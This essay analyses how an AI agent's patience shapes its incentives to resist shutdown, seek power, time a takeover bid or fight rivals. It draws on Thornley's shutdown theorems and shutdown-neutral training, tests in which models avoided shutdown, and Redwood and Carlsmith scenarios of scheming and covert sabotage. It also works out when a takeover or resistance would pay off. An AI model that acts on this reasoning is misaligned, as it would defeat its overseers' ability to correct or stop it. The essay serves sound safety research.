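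An agent's limited skill can change which options give it more influence. Turner and colleagues note that someone could in principle pick the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that they have the power to win. In a similar example, an agent chooses between a left branch with two final states that are easy to find and a right branch with three. It can reach two of the three only by picking, for each, one particular action from an astronomically large number. If rewards are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, a very patient agent that knows every action has a POWER of 3/4 on the right and 2/3 on the left. An agent that has not found the two rare actions has a POWER of only 1/2 on the right, so it has more influence on the left.

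Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, reply that the tendency to seek power does not depend on optimal choices. They consider retargetable decision-making, which can be redirected towards different outcomes by changing its settings. A satellite navigation system is retargetable because a driver can enter a new destination. If a retargetable agent can reach many outcomes by staying active and only one by shutting down, most settings will lead it to stay active, even if it often chooses badly. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, extend the earlier theorems by considering how training affects these incentives.

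Turner and Tadepalli's result weakens the objection that real systems are not optimal. But it still counts possible settings, so it does not resolve Thorstad's point that some settings are much more likely than others. According to Turner's thesis, the work on retargetable agents also shows that the share of settings that lead to power-seeking grows with the amount of power at stake. So the strength of the tendency depends on how much there is to gain, as it did for the impatient agent, which would still gather resources for a thousandfold return.

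### Keeping options open and dominating others

Even an agent that reliably avoids shutdown and keeps its options open might do nothing to dominate people. Thorstad points out that most people find money useful and try to earn some, but very few would rob a bank, because they also care about other things. Arguments for catastrophe require agents to want power so strongly that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it, and the theorems establish something much weaker. An agent with high POWER is in a good position to achieve its goals, but those goals could include helping people or saving whales. Thorstad also notes, citing Gallow, that disempowering humanity might even reduce an agent's options, because it would have fewer other agents to interact with.

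To keep the mathematics simple, Thorstad's 2026 paper leaves the restriction to average reward out of its summary of the theorems, so the shutdown result appears to hold at any γ. This makes the theorems look stronger than they are, so including the restriction would have helped Thorstad's case.

Tarsney agrees that one agent's power need not come at another's expense. If a group of friends is ordering a pizza and each would go along with any topping someone suggested, then each has absolute power over the pizza. Power becomes at least partly a contest when agents want different things and will not defer to one another. The maze is such a case, because an agent that blocks a corridor gains at the expense of the agent inside it.

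Tarsney also argues that the exact odds matter less than they might seem to, since even a 50 percent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power should worry people. But those odds assume that the agent's goals are close to random, which Thorstad disputes. Tarsney thinks it would be more informative to know how often such an agent would seek power when it was unlikely to succeed and failure would be very bad for it. Patience would probably affect the answer, but Tarsney leaves the calculation to future research.

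## Will a more patient agent pay more to avoid being switched off?

The shutdown results of Turner and colleagues apply only when γ is 1, so they do not show how patience affects an agent's reasons to keep running. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Elliott Thornley asks how much an agent would give up early on to avoid shutdown later.

Nate Soares and colleagues posed the shutdown problem in 2015. In Thornley's version, designers want an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero poses no difficulty because it has no information about its off-switch and could not interfere with it. A more capable agent might interfere by copying itself to other servers or misleading the people in charge.

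Thornley proves three theorems about such agents. The first assumes that an agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one, and that these actions affect only the probability of a press. If the agent prefers what it expects to happen without a press, it will reliably try to prevent one, and if it prefers what it expects after a press, it will try to cause one. The second theorem suggests that useful agents will usually have such a preference. In Thornley's example, an agent can discover between 0 and 5 facts in either a short run or a long one. If it always prefers more facts in runs of the same length and can rank all its options consistently, it can be indifferent in at most 6 of the 36 possible pairings of a short run with a long one.

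Neither theorem accounts for the time, energy and computing power it takes to resist shutdown. The agent could use these resources for its goals instead, so it might leave the button alone because interfering would use up too much of them. The third theorem addresses this possibility, and its result depends on how patient the agent is.

### The third theorem

Thornley describes each run as a list of utilities, one per step. For example, ⟨6, 2, shutdown⟩ means the agent gets 6 at the first step and 2 at the second, then shuts down at the third. The theorem assumes that the agent cares only about these utilities and the time of shutdown.

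An agent is minimally patient if, in at least one case, it would accept less utility at an earlier step in exchange for more at a later one. Suppose it expects utility i now and j at the next step. It would give up e now to gain ke later, so it prefers ⟨i − e, j + ke⟩ to ⟨i, j⟩. It would also refuse an extra e now if that meant losing le later, so it prefers ⟨i, j⟩ to ⟨i + e, j − le⟩. If i and j are both 10, it might prefer ⟨8, 13⟩ to ⟨10, 10⟩, and ⟨10, 10⟩ to ⟨12, 7⟩. Thornley's full version allows any other utilities before, between and after these two steps.

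For an agent that prefers to keep running, the proof has three steps:

1. The agent prefers ⟨i, j⟩ to ⟨i, shutdown⟩, by assumption.
2. It prefers ⟨i − e, j + ke⟩ to ⟨i, j⟩, because it is minimally patient.
3. It therefore prefers ⟨i − e, j + ke⟩ to ⟨i, shutdown⟩, because its preferences are transitive.

In the numerical example, the agent prefers ⟨8, 13⟩ to ⟨10, shutdown⟩, so it would accept 2 units less now to be running at the next step.

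An agent may instead prefer shutdown, perhaps because it expects to do badly from now on. It then prefers ⟨i, shutdown⟩ to ⟨i, j⟩. Since it also prefers ⟨i, j⟩ to ⟨i + e, j − le⟩, it prefers ⟨i, shutdown⟩ to ⟨i + e, j − le⟩, so it would give up e now to make sure that it shuts down. If an agent is indifferent between shutting down and continuing, both conclusions apply.

A more patient agent will give up more now for the same later gain. But the theorem applies to fairly impatient agents too. Thornley considers a fact-discovering agent that would rather find 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first. This agent would therefore give up 50 facts now to avoid shutdown and find 101 at the next step. An exponential discounter would make that trade with any γ above 0.495, a value that corresponds to an effective horizon of about two steps.

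The proof compares outcomes but does not show that an agent can exchange one for another. In ⟨8, 13⟩, the early sacrifice brings 3 extra units later, whereas giving up 2 units to disable a switch might bring only survival. How much an agent would give up for survival alone depends on how much it expects to gain afterwards.

### How much survival is worth

Suppose an agent with discount factor γ earns u at every step and will shut down at the next step unless it resists. If resisting would let it run for ever, it would gain γu + γ²u + … = γu/(1 − γ), which is the most it would give up now to resist. The table also shows how much it would give up for a limited extension.

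| What resisting gains | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 more steps | 5.9u | 9.5u | 9.9u |
| 100 more steps | 9.0u | 62.8u | 95.1u |
| All later steps | 9u | 99u | 999u |

A more patient agent would always give up more to avoid being switched off, but the difference is small when resisting gains only a short delay. When resisting gains permanent survival, the agent with a γ of 0.999 would give up 111 times as much as the one with a γ of 0.9. The more patient agent would also give up ten steps' earnings for a 1 percent chance of permanent survival.

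Patient agents would also start paying earlier. If shutdown is due in 100 steps, an agent with a γ of 0.9 would pay almost nothing today to prevent it, while one with a γ of 0.99 would pay up to about 37u and one with a γ of 0.999 up to about 905u. The least patient agent would still resist, but later, paying up to 9u just before the shutdown.

### Why designers cannot simply remove patience

Thornley thinks there is some promise in training agents to be impatient by rewarding them less for later results. But agents also need patience to be useful. An agent without even minimal patience would never give up anything now for a later gain. Since each action takes one step, which may last a fraction of a second, Thornley expects that such an agent would appear to be "flailing wildly".

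The rule for when gathering first is worthwhile gives a rough measure of this trade-off. An agent will spend ten steps on work that permanently doubles its output only if its γ is above 0.933. At that γ, it would give up at most about 14 steps' earnings to avoid immediate and permanent shutdown. If the work takes 100 steps, γ must be above 0.993, and the most the agent would give up rises to about 144 steps' earnings. An agent willing to take on longer projects will therefore give up more to survive, roughly in proportion to their length. Designers could still keep such an agent under control by making it lose even more than that if it interferes with the button.

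Designers could instead train an agent to dislike interfering with the shutdown button. Thornley doubts that this would be reliable enough on its own, because an agent could interfere in many ways, including threats, misleading arguments and decoy buttons, and might learn to avoid only the methods that came up in training. A patient agent would also have more reason to search for new methods, and to interfere despite its dislike when the stakes were high.

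### What a request to shut down changes

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the first theorem leaves out the request to shut down. That request is evidence that continuing might do serious harm, so an agent that cares about people could come to prefer shutdown after hearing it. Such an agent might also object to disobeying the request, whereas the theorem assumes that the agent does not care whether it has interfered with the button.

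The third theorem does not need that assumption, but the objection still affects how it applies. If a warning convinces an agent that continuing would be harmful, the agent is in the mirror case and would give up something to be shut down. A more patient agent would give up more. Thorstad's point therefore weakens the claim that patient agents will usually resist shutdown, if they care about human preferences. Thornley's proposal is meant for cases where designers have failed to make them care.

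Tests of existing models do not settle whether a more patient agent would give up more to avoid shutdown. Thorstad describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. When the prompt told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to shut down. These experiments varied the instructions, not the models' patience, so the results may reflect confusion about the task more than concern for later rewards.

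### Preferences only between runs of the same length

The third theorem assumes that an agent's preferences are complete. That is, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent, meaning that the slightest improvement to either option would make the agent prefer it. People's preferences are often incomplete. Someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chocolate chips over plain mint. Adding chocolate chips improves the mint for them but doesn't make them prefer it to pistachio.

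In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is everything that happens in a run up to shutdown. Such an agent might always prefer making ten paperclips to making nine in runs of equal length, but it would have no preference between a short run and a long one, however many paperclips each produced. According to Thornley, it would choose between runs of different lengths at random. The proof of the third theorem then fails at its first step, because the agent has no preference between ⟨i, j⟩ and ⟨i, shutdown⟩, and improving either option would not create one.

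Real actions rarely fix the length of a run and only make some lengths more likely than others, so this agent need not resist shutdown half the time, as it might at first seem to. Thornley argues that a competent agent will not give anything up to shift probability between outcomes when it has no preference between them, just as someone who likes every flavour equally would not bribe an ice cream seller to rig a prize wheel. Since this agent has no preference about length, it follows that it will never give anything up to change when it shuts down. Thornley calls this property Neutrality.

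In one of Thornley's examples, an agent that wants paperclips can allow or resist shutdown after the first step. If it allows shutdown, it makes 1 paperclip and has a 10 percent chance of continuing and making 2 more. If it resists, it doesn't make the first paperclip, but its chance of making the later 2 rises to 90 percent. An ordinary agent resists because it expects to make 1.8 paperclips by resisting and 1.2 by allowing shutdown. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each length of run. It allows shutdown because that gives it 1 paperclip instead of 0 in a short run and 3 instead of 2 in a long one.

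Such an agent can still be patient within a run. In another example, it can add $1 to a user's account now, or add nothing now and $3 at the next step if it is still running. The first option is better in a short run and the second is better in a long one, so Neutrality does not settle the choice. Thornley derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+, under which the agent adds up its utility over all possible run lengths, using weights that its actions cannot change. If the short and long runs have equal weight, the first option scores 1 + 1 = 2 and the second scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent chooses the second.

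An agent that satisfies Neutrality+ therefore behaves as if it could not affect its chance of shutting down at any step. An ordinary agent that cares about the future might spend ten steps building defences to reduce its risk of shutdown from 10 percent per step to 1 percent. A Neutrality+ agent would not, because the defences would reduce its income in every run without benefiting it. Designers can still make the agent more patient, so that it invests more, by giving long runs more weight.

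### Experiments up to 2026

Researchers train this behaviour with a reward that shrinks when an agent keeps choosing runs of the same length. The agent plays the same small game many times without remembering its earlier choices, so it can vary the length only by choosing at random. If it has chosen the longer of two runs ten times in a row, researchers might multiply the reward for choosing it again by 0.59 and the reward for choosing the shorter run by 1.69.

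Thornley's *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* describes the first tests of the method, on very simple agents that learned to move around a single grid. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) then trained neural networks on hundreds of grids and tested them on 200 new ones. The agents collected coins and could press a button to delay shutdown. Agents trained in the ordinary way almost always chose the same run length on a given grid, and scored zero for neutrality. The specially trained agents scored about 0.75, which corresponds to a split of about 79 to 21 between two run lengths; an even split scores 1. They also collected 74 percent of the coins available at their chosen run length, compared with 64 to 67 percent for the ordinary agents.

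The team later trained two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then gave them a new kind of choice, in which they could pay to influence when shutdown happened. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports that Qwen's average probability of paying fell from 0.62 to 0.30 after training, and Llama's from 0.42 to 0.23. Paying was the most likely choice on more than half of the prompts for both models before training, and on 1 percent or fewer afterwards.

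This is a large effect for a situation that was not in the models' training. However, a neutral agent would never pay, and these models still paid fairly often. An agent with a 30 percent chance of paying at each opportunity would have a 97 percent chance of paying at least once in ten independent opportunities. A harder test would use larger models working on long tasks.

### Would the preferences last?

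An agent with preferences like those in the ice cream example could swap mint with chocolate chips for pistachio, then pistachio for plain mint, and end up with something worse than it started with. It might fill the gaps in its preferences to protect itself from such trades. Thornley replies that it could instead make a plan and stick to it, refusing any trade that would leave it worse off than an option it had already turned down. That would remove this reason to change its preferences, provided that training also makes the agent keep to its plans.

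Thornley expects the preferences to be easier to instil than full agreement with human values, because the rule is simple and trainers can easily observe how long a run lasts. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that instilling them reliably might prove just as difficult, and plan to test this. The agents they trained with an ordinary reward learned firm preferences about run length, which suggests that the preferences Thornley proposes might not survive later training of that kind.

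A neutral agent might also prepare to resist shutdown before it knows whether its prospects are good. Suppose it could use few resources to build a robot that would protect it from shutdown only if its next step had a high payoff. The robot would raise the agent's average payoff in long runs without lowering it in short ones, so Neutrality does not rule out building it. Thornley accepts this as a weakness, but thinks such arrangements would usually take a lot of resources and be easy for people to notice.

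### What the proposal costs

Shutdown no longer deters a neutral agent. In Thornley's example, an agent can earn $1 honestly or steal $2, and will earn another $100 at the next step if it is still running. Stealing raises its chance of shutdown from 1 to 99 percent. An ordinary agent that wants as much money as possible works honestly, because it expects $100 from honest work and $3 from stealing. The neutral agent steals, because stealing brings in $1 more whether or not it is shut down. Thornley answers that people can shut the agent down and retrain it not to steal, which helps only if the first offence is not too serious.

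Thorstad argues that the method also imposes a high "safety tax", meaning a loss of performance in exchange for safety. If an agent can collect one coin in a short run or a hundred in a long one, a perfectly neutral agent chooses each half the time and averages about 50, while an ordinary agent collects 100. Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness leaves out this loss because it compares each run only with the best run of the same length, and they acknowledge that it differs from everyday usefulness. Thornley expects the loss to be smaller outside such games, where agents choose between probabilities and would not pick a length at random. A neutral agent could also still protect itself from accidents, because only an actual signal to shut down counts as shutdown. For example, a neutral robot would wait for a gap in the traffic before crossing a road.

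The proposal does not stop an agent from gathering resources to use before it shuts down. Suppose an agent can double its income by first going ten steps without any. It ends up with more in runs longer than 20 steps and less in shorter ones. A Neutrality+ agent that gives equal weight to every run length from one step up to a maximum will take this option whenever the maximum is at least 34 steps. It would do so even if it were almost certain to shut down much sooner, unless its designers had given the short runs more weight.

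Accumulating influence can also make shutdown harder by accident. Thornley imagines a neutral agent that builds a paperclip factory on top of its only shutdown button because that is the most convenient place. It would have built the factory elsewhere if that had been more convenient. Thornley suggests providing several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is very unlikely to block them all by chance.

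## Can an impatient agent be just as dangerous?

Impatience seems to make an agent safer in one way, since a less patient agent would give up less to keep running. But an agent's willingness to pursue influence also depends on how long that influence takes to gain, and some kinds of harm appeal more to agents that care little about the future.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets out what an AI would need in order to seek power against its designers' wishes in the second essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* One requirement is that the AI cares about consequences far enough ahead that it has time to gain power and use it. An AI that has ten minutes to finish a coding task may not have time to hack into extra computers, even if they would help. So whether a time horizon is short enough to be safe depends on how fast the AI can get power and use it.

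### How fast can the agent gain power?

The agent described earlier can go k steps without income to earn m times as much per step afterwards. If its γ is 0.99, it does better by gathering first only if m is above the figure shown.

| Steps needed (k) | Required multiple of present earnings (m) |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 23,000 |
| 500 | 152 |
| 100 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 1.1 |

Halving the time needed reduces the required multiple of earnings to its square root. An agent that needs 1,000 steps to take over a company's computers would almost never find it worthwhile. If it learned to do this in 100 steps, tripling its earnings would be more than enough to make the takeover worthwhile, even though its goals and patience had not changed.

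Designers could respond by making the agent less patient. To make the 100-step takeover as unattractive as the 1,000-step one was, they would have to lower γ from 0.99 to about 0.904, which would cut the effective horizon from 100 steps to about ten. The agent would also refuse to spend ten steps on honest work that permanently doubled its output.

A fixed deadline gives firmer protection, but only against slow plans. With ten minutes left, an agent gains nothing from a twelve-minute hack to get extra computers, however useful they would be. If the hack takes eight minutes, it is worthwhile only if the computers make the agent's work more than five times as fast, because the agent has just two minutes left to use them. If the hack takes one minute, a speedup of just over 11 percent is enough.

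Running an agent on faster hardware does not necessarily make it more dangerous in this way. If engineers make it act ten times as often and leave the discount factor γ per step unchanged, a plan made up only of its own actions takes as many steps as before, while one that depends on a parcel arriving takes ten times as many. The danger grows when the agent needs fewer steps because it plans better or has better tools, or when its horizon is fixed in hours or days and it can do more in that time.

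Carlsmith (2023), in *Does scheming lead to adequate future empowerment?*, gives the example of a model that cares about collecting gold coins over the next six months but could not escape human control for at least a year. The model is not patient enough to have a reason to work towards escaping. If AI progress were very fast, however, the opportunity might come within the six months. How much patience a model needs also depends on what it wants. A brief burst of activity on the internet after escaping might satisfy one model, while another might have to disempower humanity first, which would probably take longer. Carlsmith still expects many of the worst forms of power-seeking to require a decent amount of patience.

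### Quick gains and late penalties

An impatient agent can also do harm without gaining any lasting influence. Suppose an agent runs a fishery that brings in 5 units a year forever, but could catch all the fish at once and sell them for 100. With a discount factor of γ, keeping the fishery is worth 5/(1 − γ), which is less than 100 if γ is below 0.95. An agent with a lower γ would therefore destroy a fishery that a more patient agent would keep.

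Now suppose that catching all the fish requires a larger fleet, and that the agent earns nothing during the k years it spends building one. It will destroy the fishery only if γ^k × 100 is greater than 5/(1 − γ).

| Years to build the fleet (k) | Agents that destroy the fishery |
|---|---|
| 0 | γ below 0.95 |
| 1 | γ between 0.05 and 0.95 |
| 5 | γ between 0.70 and 0.93 |
| 10 | none |

When the fleet takes five years to build, patient agents keep the fishery because they value future catches, and very impatient agents keep it because they won't wait five years for the money. Only the agents in between destroy it, so harm does not rise or fall steadily with the length of an agent's horizon. Which agents do this also depends on their capability. An agent with a γ of 0.5 destroys the fishery if it can build the fleet in one year, but not if it needs five.

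AI systems might follow the same pattern. If an AI has good goals, a long horizon is best, because it leads the AI to take proper account of how its actions affect the future. As the horizon gets shorter, the AI becomes more willing to waste resources for quick results. With a very short horizon, it can do little damage and is fairly easy to control. But a very capable AI might do serious damage within hours, so its horizon might have to be only seconds, and even that might not be safe. Designers who shortened the horizon, but not by enough, could make the AI more harmful.

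This argument depends on the AI's goals. A patient AI whose goals conflict with people's would also preserve resources, but for its own purposes, and it would have more reason to take control of them. Shortening its horizon could help from the start.

Penalties that come late have little effect on impatient agents. Suppose that breaking a rule brings an agent 1 unit now and a 50 percent chance of losing 10 units later. An agent with a γ of 0.99 will obey the rule if the penalty would come within 160 steps, while an agent with a γ of 0.9 will obey only if the penalty would come within 15.

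The appendices to *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, published on the blog Cold Takes, consider how time preference might affect an imagined AI called Alex. If Alex did something alarming in the lab and people later discovered it, they would probably give it a large negative reward or retrain it. Alex might do it anyway if it cared about short-term reward, but might hold back if it cared about something longer-term. A patient AI with bad goals could therefore behave better than an impatient one for as long as people could punish it, which would make its goals harder to detect.

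In *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research compares "classic schemers", whose goals require control of the world's resources, with AIs that seek reward or something similar. It considers the reward-seekers notably safer in many ways. An AI that cares only about the reward for its current actions shares no goal with other copies of itself, and people could satisfy many such AIs with few resources. But Redwood thinks reward-seekers still pose a risk of some of the same catastrophic outcomes.

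Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes one speculative route to such an outcome. AIs that care about later reward might help other AIs take over because they expect those AIs to reward them afterwards. Even an AI that cares only about immediate reward might help if it believed it was in a simulation run by a future AI, which could reward it straight away.

### When would an agent make its bid?

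Patience also affects when an agent acts. *Discounting, Values, and Decisions* (Quah and Strulovici, 2013) studies agents that choose when to stop an activity for good and collect whatever it is then worth, as a job seeker does by accepting an offer. It counts one agent as more patient than another if the ratio of the first agent's discount weight to the second's never falls as the delay grows. It proves that the more patient agent never stops earlier, provided that both can stop at any time, that the final payoff is never negative, and that the agents control only when to stop. The result holds even if payoffs are uncertain.

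Suppose that continuing brings losses first and gains later. The patient agent gives the gains more weight relative to the losses, so it may continue when the impatient agent stops. If the gains come first, both agents can collect them and stop before the losses begin, so the impatient agent has no reason to stay longer. A patient job seeker therefore searches for longer, even if the cost of searching changes or they learn about the market along the way.

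Quah and Strulovici extend the result to hyperbolic discounters, as long as one is more patient than the other at every date. They also show that a sophisticated agent never stops later than a naive one with the same discounting. For example, the naive agent cashed in the fund at 190, while the sophisticated one cashed it in at 100.

An agent planning an irreversible bid for power faces a similar choice between acting now and waiting. Suppose its chance of success is 10 percent now and rises by 1 percentage point per step until it reaches 90 percent. The agent earns nothing while it waits and gets nothing if the bid fails. It should wait another step as long as its discount factor γ times the next step's chance of success is at least its current chance.

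| γ | Steps the agent waits | Chance of success when it bids |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 10% |
| 0.95 | 10 | 20% |
| 0.98 | 40 | 50% |
| 0.99 | 80 | 90% |

The size of the prize does not affect these figures, because it multiplies the value of bidding at every date equally. The impatient agent tries early and will probably fail, and its failure would warn people about similar agents. The most patient agent gives no such warning for 80 steps and then probably succeeds.

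Weak attempts are still dangerous if there are many of them. If ten independent attempts each have a 10 percent chance of success, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one succeeds. An early attempt could also do a lot of damage even if the agent failed to gain lasting power.

### Expecting replacement

A patient agent may also attempt a takeover early if it expects to lose its chance. *Can the AI afford to wait?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers an AI in training that has a goal its developers didn't intend. Further training might change that goal, or the developers might abandon the model for a better one. Either would be a disaster by the AI's current standards, so it might attempt a takeover sooner and with less ability than people expect. The essay suggests that the AI would find the best time to act by weighing the rate of "goal decay" against the rate at which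 its odds of success were improving.

A constant risk of replacement works like a lower discount factor. In the example above, the agent with a γ of 0.99 waits until its chance of success is 90 percent. If it also faces a 1 percent risk of replacement at each step, it bids when its chance of success reaches 50 percent. With a 4 percent risk, it bids at 20 percent, the same as an agent with a γ of 0.95 and no such risk. An early attempt is therefore poor evidence that an agent is impatient.

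The argument is weaker if training changes the goal only slightly, because a later version of the AI would still do much of what the present one wants. Carlsmith describes a similar case with three generations of a model, in which only the third can escape. The first has a reason to prepare for that escape only if the third is likely to share its goals. Some readers of the Effective Altruism Forum essay objected that the first AIs able to attempt a takeover might not weigh the timing rationally. One argued that an AI with poor odds would probably try trade, negotiation or open advocacy for its values first.

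An AI that expects to be replaced may still decide not to attempt a takeover. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* describes an imagined AI called CoCo-Q, which would like to take power but will soon be obsolete. It never attempts a takeover because no opportunity justifies the risk of getting caught. Instead, it quietly sabotages research that might expose it or change its goals. An AI in this position might also try to help a successor that shared its goals, or accept a deal with people.

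When a bid for power is unlikely to succeed, impatience can make an agent less likely to attempt it. Suppose an agent earns 1 unit per step and expects to be replaced after ten steps. It can instead bid for power now, with a 1 percent chance of earning m units per step forever and a 99 percent chance of getting nothing. An agent with a discount factor (γ) of 0.99 will bid if m is above 9.6, but one with a γ of 0.9 will bid only if m is above 65. Patience makes power more attractive, though it also makes an agent more willing to wait for better odds.

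### When patience leads to earlier action

If the odds will never improve, a patient agent has no reason to wait. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models an AI that can permanently remove people's ability to shut it down. It always succeeds if it tries, and the cost of trying never changes, so it should act immediately or not at all. If acting costs it only the current step's earnings, it acts when

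γ > 1/(1 + √p),

where p is the chance of shutdown at each step. The threshold is 0.91 when p is 1 percent and 0.59 when p is 50 percent. In this model the patient agents act at once and the impatient ones never do. Saklakov adds that people who foresee this may shut the AI down first. If the AI expected that, p would be higher, and it would need less patience to act.

Saklakov concludes that a very short-sighted agent (γ = 0.5) would essentially never act, even if it faced a 50 percent chance of shutdown at every step. However, the AI in the model earns no more per step after taking control than before. If control raised its earnings by more than a third, this agent would act too, provided that acting still meant giving up only one step's earnings.

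A patient agent may also act before an impatient one when it faces an unavoidable loss that grows with time. Quah and Strulovici give the example of a chore that gets worse. If the chore lowers the agent's reward by 10 units now or 20 units in ten steps, an agent with a γ of 0.99 does it now, while one with a γ of 0.9 puts it off. An AI would be in the same position if it thought conflict with people was inevitable and would become more damaging with time.

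The order can reverse again if an agent can improve its own prospects. In another of Quah and Strulovici's examples, an agent can collect a large payoff on a certain date if it has built something up to a required level by then. A patient agent prepares, collects the payoff and stops, while an impatient agent doesn't prepare and stops later or never. In the bidding example, the odds improved without any effort. If improving them took effort, a patient agent might be ready to bid after 40 steps while an impatient one never prepared at all.

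Rivals can also make waiting risky, and Quah and Strulovici's theorem does not cover them because it deals with a single agent. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes a world in which many groups control AIs that can improve themselves, and the first to attack probably wins. Suppose a rival has a 10 percent chance at each step of acting first and taking the prize. The agent with a γ of 0.99 would then bid immediately, with a 10 percent chance of success, instead of waiting 80 steps. If the rival reasons the same way, each may bid early only because it expects the other to.

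But other AIs can also make a bid harder to win. Carlsmith notes that somewhat weaker AIs would already be improving cybersecurity when the first superintelligent AI arrived, and would help to monitor it. If they reduced a bid's chance of success enough, even an AI that feared its rivals would do better not to make one.

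## Does patience lead to cooperation or to conflict?

Rivals can push an agent to seek power early, but agents that deal with each other repeatedly also have a reason to avoid fighting. Whether patience strengthens that reason depends on when the losses and gains from a fight arrive.

### The threat of retaliation

In a prisoner's dilemma, two agents each choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Suppose each gets 3 units if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. If they meet only once, each does better by cheating, whatever the other does.

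Now suppose they meet at every step, and each will cooperate until the other cheats and then cheat for ever. Cooperating is worth 3/(1 − γ). Cheating brings 5 now and 1 at every later step, which is worth 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperating is at least as good when

γ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

At a γ of 0.9, cooperation is worth 30 units and cheating only 14. Patience makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, because if each agent expects the other to cheat, both will cheat, however patient they are.

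The threat works only if the meetings have no known end. In a final meeting neither agent has anything to lose by cheating, so both cheat. If they foresee this, they have no reason to cooperate in the meeting before it either, and so on back to the start. An uncertain end is less damaging, but it lowers the effective discount factor. If each meeting has a 50 percent chance of being the last, an agent with a γ of 0.99 has an effective factor of 0.495, just below the threshold.

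Each agent must also be able to see the other cheat. If an agent takes n steps to notice cheating, the cheater collects 5 units on each of those steps, and cooperation requires γ^n to be at least 0.5. With a delay of ten steps, γ must be at least 0.933.

Finally, the victim can retaliate only if it survives. If an agent could eliminate the other by cheating and still collect 5 units at every step, it would cheat at any γ.

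### When one victory lasts

Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000), in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*, argue that two sides may fight even if neither is mistaken about the other. A settlement lets them share what is available today, but each gives up the chance of a permanent advantage. The rewards of winning compound if the side that does better today also does better tomorrow.

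Suppose two sides split an income of 10 units per step equally, and each spends 2 on weapons to deter the other, which leaves it with 3. A war would destroy 4 units of the current step's income, and each side would have an even chance of winning. The winner would take all 10 units at every later step and would no longer need weapons. On average, each side would get 1 unit in the step when they fight and 5 in each later step.

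| Choice | Payoff now | Average payoff at each later step | Better than peace when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peace or cooperation | 3 | 3 | – |
| Cheating, then retaliation | 5 | 1 | γ is below 0.5 |
| Decisive war | 1 | 5 | γ is above 0.5 |

Patience discourages cheating, which brings a gain first and a loss later, but it encourages a decisive war, where the loss comes before the gain. In this example, the long-run gain from war comes entirely from no longer needing weapons. If the two sides could trust each other to disarm, each would get 5 units at every step of peace, and neither would want a war at any γ.

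Cooperation needs both sides to be patient enough, but either side can start a war alone. So when their discount factors differ, the threat of retaliation can work only if the less patient side is patient enough to be deterred by it, and a decisive war breaks out if the more patient side is patient enough to start one.

Some experimental evidence supports the link between patience and war. *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2014) tested a related theory in the laboratory and found that open conflict became more likely as the future became more important. The experiment concerned disputes that the two sides could not settle with a complete contract, so it does not contradict the case for cooperation in an ordinary repeated game.

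### Shifting power

War can also appeal to a side that is strong now but expects to weaken. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) shows that large, rapid shifts in power can cause wars that leave both sides worse off than a deal would have.

For example, two states share a territory that yields 100 units per step. A war would permanently destroy a fifth of the yield and give the winner the rest. The stronger state has a 70 percent chance of winning now but only a 20 percent chance from the next step onwards. If it fights now, it can expect 56 units per step. If it waits, it can get at most 100 units in this step and 36 in each later one, because the other state could then expect 64 by fighting and would not accept less. The declining state therefore attacks if its discount factor γ is above 0.69.

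Both states would prefer a permanent split of 60 units for the declining state and 40 for the rising one. But the rising state cannot bind itself to that split, and it would demand more once it was strong. Powell calls this a commitment problem.

Slower shifts in power are less dangerous, but slowing the shift helps less when the declining state is patient. If the rising state's chance of winning grew from 30 to 80 percent in five equal steps, a declining state with a γ of 0.9 would keep the peace, while one with a γ of 0.99 would still attack at once.

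An advantage to striking first can have the same effect, because a side that negotiates gives that advantage to its opponent. With the same war losses, very patient states cannot keep the peace if a side's chance of winning is more than 25 percentage points higher when it strikes first than when its opponent does.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies this theory to AI systems with roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with people's. He expects power to shift quickly as AI capabilities grow, perhaps in sudden jumps, which would make it hard for either side to trust a bargain. His proposals include capping improvements in AI capabilities.

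In such a conflict, people would be the declining side and might want to shut AI systems down while they still could, just as an AI that expects to be replaced may attempt a takeover early. The more each side cared about the future, the stronger its reason to act early would be.

### A patient ruler

Goldstein leaves out AI systems so powerful that they would lose almost nothing in a war. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) considers such a system and finds that patience could restrain it. The argument draws on the economist Mancur Olson's work on autocrats, who avoid taking everything because they have a stake in their subjects' output.

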